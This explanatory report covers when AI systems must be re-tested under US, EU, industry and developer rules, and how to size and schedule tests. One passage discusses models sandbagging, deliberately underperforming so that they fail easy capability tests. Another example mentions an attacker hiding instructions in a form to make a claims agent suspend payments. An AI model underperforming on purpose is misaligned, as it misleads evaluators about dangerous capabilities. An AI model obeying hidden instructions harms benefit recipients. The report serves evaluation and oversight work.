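The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, which the supervisors describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a credit-scoring model bought from a vendor but not a language-model agent that freezes customers' accounts. Detailed guidance on agents might be out of date within months, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. But rapid change is also a reason to test more often, as NIST recognises in its criteria for monitoring.

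Banks still have to manage the risks of generative AI under the general expectations that apply to everything they do, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must resolve many questions about agents themselves. Bank supervisors said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

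### A private standard with a fixed interval

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also works on insurance for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes it as covering agents from defining their use to monitoring them in production. It addresses data and privacy, security, and safety, among other subjects, and its safeguards include third-party testing.

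The 2025 version of the AIUC-1 certification standard called for outside testers to examine an AI agent at least every three months. They test for harmful outputs, invented facts, unsafe use of software tools, and vulnerability to attacks such as instructions hidden in a document. AIUC revises the standard often, so the required intervals may have changed.

A three-month testing interval is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a model has changed. But the interval does not vary with impact level, so an agent that books meeting rooms is tested as often as one that suspends benefits. AIUC has a commercial interest in selling certification, though an insurer also has reason to want tests that predict losses. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC agreed with a list of AI risks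 that includes declining performance and dependence on third parties, both of which are reasons to repeat tests.

### Where the three deployers fall

The meeting summaries are outside the top risk tier in both the US and the EU. That would change in the US if managers began relying on summaries of disciplinary meetings to decide whom to punish, because OMB presumes that AI used for such decisions is high-impact.

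The benefits chatbot is the hardest system to classify. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes people's ability to apply for critical services and benefits. Treating the chatbot as high-impact is the more cautious course, because a pensioner who misses a deadline after a wrong answer loses access to the benefit. The agency could argue against this classification on the grounds that the chatbot only provides information and officials decide each claim on its own record. The chatbot's security rating was moderate, but M-25-21 has no middle tier, so the agency must either meet every requirement or has no duty under the memo to test. In the EU, the agency would mainly have to disclose that the chatbot is AI, unless the chatbot began to judge who is eligible.

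The claims agent is in the top tier under both sets of rules. The EU entries in the table assume that the three public bodies were in the EU and that the new application dates had passed. Bank guidance would not cover the three systems, even if a bank ran them, because they all use generative AI.

| Rule and tier | Scope of testing | Cadence | Trigger for new tests | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
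| M-25-21, high-impact | Expected real-world results; then performance, security and harm to rights | Periodic; the agency sets the interval | Significant modification | C, and arguably B |
| M-25-21, all other uses | No required tests | None | None, unless the use becomes high-impact | A, and arguably B |
| EU AI Act, high-risk | All requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Before release, then monitoring; the system provider sets the interval | Substantial modification | C |
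| EU AI Act, lower tiers | No required tests for a deployer | None | None, unless the use becomes high-risk | A and B |
| US bank guidance (2026), no named tiers | Validation and monitoring, including of vendor models | The bank sets the interval; nothing is enforceable | The bank decides | None |
| AIUC-1 (2025 version), no impact tiers | Harmful outputs, invented facts, tool use and resistance to attack | At least every three months | The calendar | C, and possibly B, if they volunteer |

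## When must model developers test again?

The provider of the hosted model that all three deployers rent sets its own testing schedule. That schedule depends mainly on what the model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and little on whether a particular customer uses it for meeting summaries or benefit claims. Deployers inherit the results, so they need to know what prompts a new round of tests and what lets a provider skip one.

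### The EU's code for the most capable models

The most detailed rules are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a provider that signs can show it complies with the AI Act by following the Code. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list, so a deployer using one of their models can't assume that it went through the Code's tests.

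The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

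Providers must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions

They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each of the four risks, the provider defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. These tiers have a different purpose from the US government's category of high-impact AI, which depends on the decision that the AI influences. Even frequent testing for the four risks doesn't cover errors such as a chatbot giving a pensioner the wrong deadline.

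### Full assessments and lighter tests

The Code has two levels of testing. A full assessment has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and describes how each might lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements in the model.
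4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

In a full assessment, evaluators must try to draw out everything the model can do (elicitation), using at least as much skill as a realistic attacker would. That can mean giving the model better tools or training it further. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Outside evaluators must normally run tests as well, unless the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified.

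Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests, which may be automatic and don't have to meet the same standard. Each provider chooses what triggers these tests and justifies the choice in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages these risks. Triggers can be based on elapsed time, training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computing power per answer, or new tools for the model. For example, a provider might run the same set of hacking tasks each time training compute doubles. If the score jumped, the provider would have to test more widely or more deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

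In a full assessment, providers may reuse any part of the model's earlier assessments that is "still appropriate". They can therefore inherit their own results, so the question of whether an old result still holds comes up before a deployer is involved.

### Updates after release

Providers must complete a full assessment before a model goes on the EU market. They then have to keep their Model Report, the document that justifies the release to the Commission's AI Office, up to date. If a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report. The Code gives several examples of such grounds:

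- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, perhaps through further training.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods have appeared, or new evidence suggests that the old tests do not reflect real use.

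When the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip that update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it as the provider's most capable in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The provider reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

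These rules partly fill the gap that FedRAMP leaves around model updates. If a new version of the hosted model had materially different tendencies, such as refusing far fewer harmful requests, the provider would have to complete a full assessment of at least the systemic risks before release.

Deployers might still not hear about a reassessment. The provider sends its reports to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The benefits agency could be running a model that its provider reassessed last month and not know what had changed or why.

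### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

Providers often release several versions of a model at once, with a large one for difficult work and smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Testing each in full would be expensive and might not reveal much. The Code therefore lets a provider do less testing on a model that it can show to be no riskier than one already assessed. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for reduced testing on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

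The provider first needs a safe reference model. A model can serve as one if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report. A model that was on the market before July 10, 2025 can qualify without the assessment or report. In both cases the provider must know the reference model well, including its design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes the provider has this knowledge if it developed the model itself. For anyone else's model, the provider needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights, which in practice rules out a competitor's closed model.

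The provider then compares the new model with the reference model and must establish all of the following:

1. It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on light, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
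3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to expect an increase.

It must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything that it does not know about the reference model.

In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, illustrated the idea with Anthropic's models. Suppose Anthropic trains Opus together with two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. If it can show that Opus is safe, and it gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it has most of what it needs to treat them as similarly safe.

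A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. The provider does not have to publish a summary of the model's report, but it must still write the report and send it to the AI Office.

The provider judges whether the model qualifies and explains its reasoning in the Model Report. It doesn't need the AI Office to approve the comparison before release. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to say why the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to include the detailed comparison, so the AI Office might see that comparison only after people have started using the model.

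There is a good case for the provision because qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and their time is better spent on the strongest model than on weaker related models. But a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment. The second condition also measures ability, and a smaller model could match the larger model's scores while being easier to persuade to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The third condition should catch this, but it covers only "known" differences, and a provider that hasn't compared the two models' refusals may not know of any.

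Providers also have to revisit these decisions if the reference model loses its status, perhaps because of an incident. They then have six months to find another reference model or complete everything they skipped. During those months, deployers could be relying on a comparison that the provider no longer supports. A similarly safe model that skipped parts of the full assessment arguably cannot become a reference model. If it could, small increases in risk within the margin of error might add up over several generations.

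Switching to a smaller model from the same family would probably not matter much for the meeting summaries. The benefits agency should be more careful if it switches its claims agent to save money, because the cheaper model may have no public risk summary and no testing by anyone outside its developer.

### The developers' own triggers

Leading developers wrote safety frameworks before the Code existed, and most of the early frameworks set numerical triggers. Many used effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

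Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Below both thresholds, Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the strictest compute trigger of the three, a twofold increase.

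These numbers have mostly disappeared. The table sets the early triggers beside those in later versions.

| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three months of improvements after training (six months from October 2024) | A report every 3 to 6 months on all publicly released models, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model or a significantly riskier internal one (July 2026) |
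| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim (2024) | First external release of a new frontier model, then any later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (September 2025) |
| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute, or a major advance in algorithms (2023) | Every frontier model planned for release, unexpectedly large gains from an update, and changes in deployment that make old reports inapplicable (April 2025) |

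Anthropic (2026) explained its first change on a page about the policy's history. It acknowledged finishing one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and wrote that the delay had allowed better elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The company concluded that the three-month interval had led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones, so it doubled the interval. This is the company's own account of why it relaxed its rule, but it fits the trade-off between frequency and depth on a fixed budget.

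Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds above, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

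A six-month deadline for reports is easy to check, but a new report may not include new tests. Anthropic's policy requires evaluation results for each model but doesn't limit how old they can be. The extra analyses depend on whether Anthropic considers a model "significantly" more capable.

One advantage of the old compute trigger over a fixed interval was that it required more frequent testing when progress sped up. Anthropic uses ninefold growth in effective compute as an example of a year's normal progress. At that rate, a developer would reach a fourfold increase about every seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, this would take less than four months, while a six-month testing interval would not change. But effective compute is hard to estimate, and outsiders can't check it. A model can also become more dangerous without extra training, for example by gaining access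 to tools.

The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties new assessments to releases and material changes. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). These are set below its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner.

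Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a change in deployment alone can reopen an assessment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU Code, and described the older document as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). All three companies have signed the Code, so they must also meet its triggers for models on the EU market, whatever their own frameworks contain.

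### What the frameworks left out, and what California added

Replacing numbers with words such as "significantly" and "materially" gives developers room to use their judgement but makes their promises harder to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI assessed how specific the promises were by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

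Several of the missing elements affect re-testing. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified in advance. A re-testing trigger doesn't help much with such risks, because it only repeats tests for risks already identified. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so an outsider often could not tell which test result would change a decision. The team also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

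These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version. The EU Code partly addresses the first problem by requiring full assessments to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, makes such frameworks a legal requirement for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a compute threshold. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Each developer's framework explains what counts as a substantial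 modification.

SB 53 sets no testing interval. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A precise trigger, such as a fourfold increase in compute, is easier to break than a promise to test after "significant" changes, so the law may encourage companies to keep their triggers vague. However, companies must justify each change to their frameworks, which would make the removal of a numerical trigger visible.

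### Which test is proportionate?

Once a trigger has fired, someone must decide how demanding the new test should be. EU law requires the regulator's measures to be proportionate, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine what this could mean for AI tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. The paper proposes three conditions that an evaluation should meet when a regulator requires it.

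A test should be suitable, meaning that it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It has to resemble real conditions, detect real differences between models, relate to the specific risk, and follow sound measurement practice. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, is poor at detecting differences between them.

A repeat test should be necessary, meaning that no other test gives at least as much information with less burden. That burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

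The burden of retesting should not be clearly out of proportion to the information gained. A regulator can ask for more testing if the model appears riskier or will reach more people, and less if the provider is small.

Their example is a malicious user who wants an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing test methods:

- HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It shows the model the relevant sections of code, which contain flaws that the test's designers planted. A real attacker would not have this help.
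- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so it can show where a model gets stuck. Evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems to run it.
- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and requires the model to find and exploit them from start to finish. It gives the most reliable statistics and appears to cost the most.

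HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym can all be necessary in the legal sense, because each offers some level of information that the other two can't provide more cheaply. The regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and move to BountyBench, and then perhaps CyberGym, if the result was unclear or suggested a higher risk. Mougan and colleagues point out that this resembles the Code's approach, in which lighter tests can lead to fuller ones.

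### Why failing an easy test is informative

This approach relies on failure being more informative than success. A model that can't exploit a flaw after someone has pointed it to the right section of code is very unlikely to find and exploit one on its own, but a model that succeeds with that help may still be unable to find flaws itself.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Of 1,000 models, 200 could carry out the real attack. Of those 200, 196 pass the easy test, and so do 480 of the 800 that could not carry out the attack.

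- Of the 324 models that fail the easy test, only 4 are dangerous, or about 1%.
- Of the 676 that pass, 196 are dangerous, or about 29%.

The chance that any one of these models was dangerous was 20% before the test. If a model fails, that chance falls to about 1%, which could be low enough to stop testing. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%, so the evaluators need a harder test to learn more. The cheap test saves the most money on weaker models. A model at the frontier will probably pass, so it may make sense for its provider to start with the more demanding tests.

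The argument does not hold if a capable model can fail the easy test for some other reason. It might refuse to take part, the evaluators might give it poor tools, or it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose 60 of the 200 dangerous models failed for reasons like these. The share of dangerous models among those that fail would rise from about 1% to 16%, barely below the share before the test. A provider that wants to stop after the easy test has to show that the model performed as well as it could. The Code requires full assessments to use methods that reduce the risk of underperformance, and asks for enough staff to catch refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The lighter tests at trigger points do not have to meet either requirement, although they are the ones most likely to end the testing early.

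Deployers can use the same logic, but for them success is the reassuring result. Failure on the provider's hacking test is reassuring because the test measures a dangerous ability. When the benefits agency gives its chatbot 20 simple questions about deadlines, it is measuring an ability it needs. If the chatbot gets several wrong, the agency can stop testing and fix it. If the chatbot gets them all right, the agency still knows little about how it handles a confused pensioner with an unusual claim, so it needs the harder and more expensive test.

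## How can test size and frequency be calculated from the possible harm?

A benefits chatbot that answers 20 test questions correctly could still be getting one real question in seven wrong. The calculation behind that figure also gives the number of error-free tests an agency needs to rule out a particular failure rate. Engineers use a related calculation to decide how often to check equipment that can break without anyone noticing, such as a backup generator. Both calculations start from the possible harm and rely on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

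### How many clean tests

Suppose a chatbot answers wrongly with probability p, and the tests are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next.

1. The chatbot passes one test with probability 1 − p.
2. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. If the true failure rate is p or higher, the agency wants a perfect score to have a chance of 5% or less. It therefore needs (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.
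4. Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. An agency that sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients.

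The table applies the rule to Deployer B's chatbot, assuming that it answers 200,000 questions a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed (exact) | Rule of thumb, 3/p | Wrong answers a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 20 |

The last column of the table accounts for possible harm. The agency decides how many wrong answers a year it could tolerate and uses that limit to calculate the number of tests. A limit of 200 wrong answers requires about 3,000 tests with no errors, and a limit of 20 requires about 30,000.

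If one test fails, the agency needs about 470 tests instead of 300 to support the 1% claim. A provider's result of 98 refusals out of 100 harmful requests is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 6%. The 1% and 6% figures are upper limits, and the actual rates may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are.

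An agency can combine the results of several test rounds if nothing has changed between them. Ten clean rounds of 300 tests then support the same claim as one clean round of 3,000. After a model update, the agency has to restart the count unless it has good reason to think the old results still apply.

### How often to test

The interval calculation comes from the theory of inspection. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, credit the best-known version to Barlow and colleagues. In that model, a system can fail without anyone noticing, each inspection costs a fixed sum, and each day that a failure goes undetected costs more. A simple version for AI systems needs four quantities:

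- K is the cost of one round of tests.
- λ is the number of unnoticed faults that arise in a year.
- h is the harm that one fault would cause per year until someone finds it.
- T is the interval between rounds, in years.

The agency runs 1/T rounds a year, which cost K/T. A fault can arise at any point between two rounds, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains. It does hT/2 of harm in that time, and λ faults a year do λhT/2. The yearly cost is therefore

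K/T + λhT/2.

Testing more often raises the K/T part and lowers the harm. The total is smallest where its slope, −K/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2K/(λh)).

At that interval, the agency spends the same amount on testing as it loses to hidden faults. *Shock model*, course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses an equation of the same form for safety equipment, but replaces h with the cost of an accident multiplied by the rate of gas leaks or fires.

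The figures below are invented for illustration. They are based on a cost of $2,000 per round of testing and four faults a year. The last column shows the interval between rounds if only one fault arises each year.

| Deployer | Harm per fault per year | Best interval | Yearly cost of tests and harm | Best interval with one fault a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, meeting summaries | $10,000 | 115 days | $12,600 | 231 days |
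| B, public questions | $100,000 | 37 days | $40,000 | 73 days |
| C, claims agent | $1,000,000 | 12 days | $126,500 | 23 days |

Potential harm rises a hundredfold from A to C, but the interval shortens only tenfold because it varies with the inverse square root of the harm. On these figures, a fixed three-month interval like the one in the 2025 version of AIUC-1 would suit the meeting summaries fairly well but would be about eight times too long for the claims agent.

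Agencies will rarely know h precisely, but the calculation still works with a rough estimate. An estimate of h that is four times too high halves the interval, which raises the yearly cost by 25%. In a numerical example, Kaio and Osaki compared the best possible schedule with three simpler approximations, and each approximation cost less than 0.5% more.

The formula assumes that every round finds every fault. A round of 300 tests has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of requests, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects 0.1%. Kaio and Osaki extended the model to inspections that miss a failure with probability b, which shortens the best interval by a factor of √((1 + b)/(1 − b)). For a fault that each round misses 74% of the time, B's interval would fall from 37 days to 14. Larger rounds might be cheaper than more frequent ones, especially if setting up a round costs more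 than running extra questions.

It also assumes that the agency fixes each fault as soon as it finds one. If repairs to the claims agent took two weeks, the four faults would do about $153,000 of further harm a year, more than the total yearly cost in the table. C would gain more from being able to switch the agent off within an hour than from any change to its testing schedule.

### Testing when something changes

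Testing on a fixed schedule suits faults that can arise at any time without warning. When the agency knows of a change that might cause a fault, it should test the system before the change reaches the public.

Suppose B's provider announces six updates a year, and three of the four yearly faults arrive with them. If the agency tests every update before adopting it, the six rounds cost $12,000 and catch those three faults before they do any harm. The fourth fault arises unannounced. Because updates are two months apart, the next round finds it after a month on average, when it has done about $8,300 of harm. The total is around $20,000, half the cost of the calendar schedule.

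Testing only at updates can leave a system untested for too long when updates are far apart. With one silent fault a year, B's best test interval is 73 days, so the agency should test B at every update and also whenever 73 days pass without an update. The limit for the claims agent is 23 days, so it would need scheduled tests between most updates.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a similar view of when to update estimates of AI risk. Participants did not agree on a frequency, but they generally thought that substantive changes, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates, and that a fixed schedule alone would be too slow in some periods and wasteful in others. Stelling and colleagues argue against relying only on events, criticising a developer's promise to test again after meaningful new capabilities because by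 the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle.

One deployed agent gives a rough idea of how much can change without notice. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. The firm logged three changes to the live agent during that period, but excluding them hardly altered the estimated rate of drift. The largest jump came around June 1, seven weeks after the most recent logged change. The cause could have been an unlogged change to a setting, a silent update by the model's supplier, or a different mix of candidates.

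Zhang and Esposito calculated that after about five weeks without evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether a shift as large as the biggest in its logs had happened. That estimate rests on only 14 batches, and the plausible range is one to 21 weeks. They also derived a formula for the testing interval under gradual drift, √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of a batch, q is how fast reliability drifts, and κ is the cost of being uncertain about reliability. The formula has the same square-root form as the one for sudden faults. They didn't calculate the firm's best interval because they lacked figures for c and κ.

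Repeated tests are useful only if the scores are comparable. One of micro1's reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another did. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores flattened, hiding an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations. An agency that changes its graders or grading model should therefore have the old and new graders score some of the same answers.

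### How monitoring shortens the hidden time

Some faults can be noticed without a test. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system whose failure is discovered at an inspection or when symptoms appear, whichever happens first. Monitoring AI in use means watching for such symptoms, for example by charting the number of payments the claims agent suspends each day.

If the chart revealed three of the four yearly faults within a day, scheduled tests would mainly have to find the remaining one, and C's interval could lengthen from 12 days to 23. But monitoring is more likely to catch some faults than others. People whose payments stop by mistake will complain, but people who are wrongly paid probably won't, so the scheduled tests should concentrate on finding wrongful payments.

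Complaints also undercount failures, because many people who have a bad experience never report it. At micro1, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which fits the reviewers' finding that the agent was improving. Zhang and Esposito therefore treat the drop only as evidence of the direction of change.

### Test questions are not random draws from real use

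The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of question in the test. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim about reliability has to specify the users and how often they make each kind of request. In his example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A deployer whose users asked nine easier questions for every harder one would see about 87% correct answers, and one whose users asked an even mix would see about 73%.

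B could draw its test questions at random from its own logs, with personal details removed, but rare, serious cases would hardly appear. Zhao suggests testing such cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results to match how often the cases really occur.

Independence is harder to achieve. If an agency writes 300 scenarios and words each one ten ways, its 3,000 tests count as somewhere between 300 and 3,000 independent ones, and the agency can't easily tell where in that range they fall. If wording never mattered, they would count as only 300, and a system that passed them all would have ruled out a failure rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. But wording does matter. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared five wordings of the same harmful requests. On average across models, one wording revealed 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all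 five revealed, and three wordings revealed 85%.

Repeating the same question matters too, because a model may answer it differently each time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three attempts. For any one prompt, three attempts without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%.

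*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the worst case when tests are not independent. In its example, a target used at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a safety system may fail at most once per 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, showing this with 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure. If they are strongly correlated, a system that misses the target can still have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. This could happen if all the tests were too easy or the grader overlooked failures.

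They also modelled a cautious assessor who allows for a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero, because a perfect record becomes more likely to be explained by a flaw in the testing. An agency with thousands of clean results should therefore plant some known failures to check that its graders catch them.

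### Attackers and rare failures

Attackers send unusual requests and can keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The same arithmetic makes 3,000 tests without a failure convincing, so that result offers little reassurance against a person willing to try 3,000 times. Skilled attackers also learn from each refusal and usually need fewer attempts.

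The interval formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, but an attacker who discovered that the claims agent follows instructions hidden in a form could suspend thousands of payments in an afternoon, well within a 12-day interval.

At large scale, even very rare failures happen regularly. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million requests would take about 30 million tests without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. They estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful output, which can be above zero even for requests that the model nearly always refuses. They then used the ten highest probabilities to fit a line showing how the highest values grow with the number of requests, and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

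Forecasts of misuse risk across 90,000 requests, made from 900 test requests, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and the misuse experiments did not include attackers who adapt. Most of the experiments read probabilities directly from the model, which a deployer renting a hosted model may be unable to do.

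### Harm that has no price

The interval formula gives strange results for catastrophic harm. If h were $10 billion a year, the formula would schedule a $2,000 round of tests for the claims agent about every three hours, though a round that cheap would be unlikely to find the fault. Minimising the average yearly cost also makes little sense when a single failure could kill people or destroy the organisation, because later years without failures can't make up for it.

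Safety engineers often set a ceiling on risk instead. Nakagawa (1980) chose the inspection interval for a standby electric generator by limiting the probability that it has failed when someone needs it. The same method works for a safeguard such as C's limit on how many payments the agent can suspend without approval. Suppose this limit stops working once every two years on average, and the agency wants it working 99% of the time. It is out of order for a fraction λT/2 of the time, so T can be at most 2 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.04 years, or about 15 days. Raising the target to 99.9% would shorten the interval to a day and a half. Under a ceiling, the interval shrinks in direct proportion to the risk allowed, without a square root to soften the change.

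A ceiling on risk can also show which tests could be run less often. Sparre (1999), in *Risk Based Test Interval and Maintenance Optimisation Application and Uses*, studied test intervals at a Swedish nuclear plant, Oskarshamn 1, for the country's nuclear inspectorate. He kept the calculated risk of losing core cooling constant and looked for the fewest tests that would achieve it. Tests that reduced the risk a lot became more frequent, and those that barely affected it became rarer. The results were fairly stable, but they changed significantly when he analysed a different configuration of the plant.

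Sparre could estimate λ from years of recorded failures of pumps and valves at Nordic plants, but nobody has a comparable record for the worst things an AI model might do. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule designed to limit the worst possible cost when the probability of failure is unknown, but calculating it still requires a figure for the loss from an undetected failure.

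## When may one organisation rely on another's test results?

An agency needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, and it may have to start again after every model update, so it has good reason to use results that another organisation has already produced. Buyers of cloud services, car parts and aircraft software have long faced the same choice, and each field has rules for it. The rules differ mainly in the burden of proof. Under US cloud rules, an agency has to accept an existing assessment unless it can justify doing more, whereas engineers who build cars and aircraft have to show that an existing result applies to their own case before they rely on it.

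### Presuming that a cloud assessment is adequate

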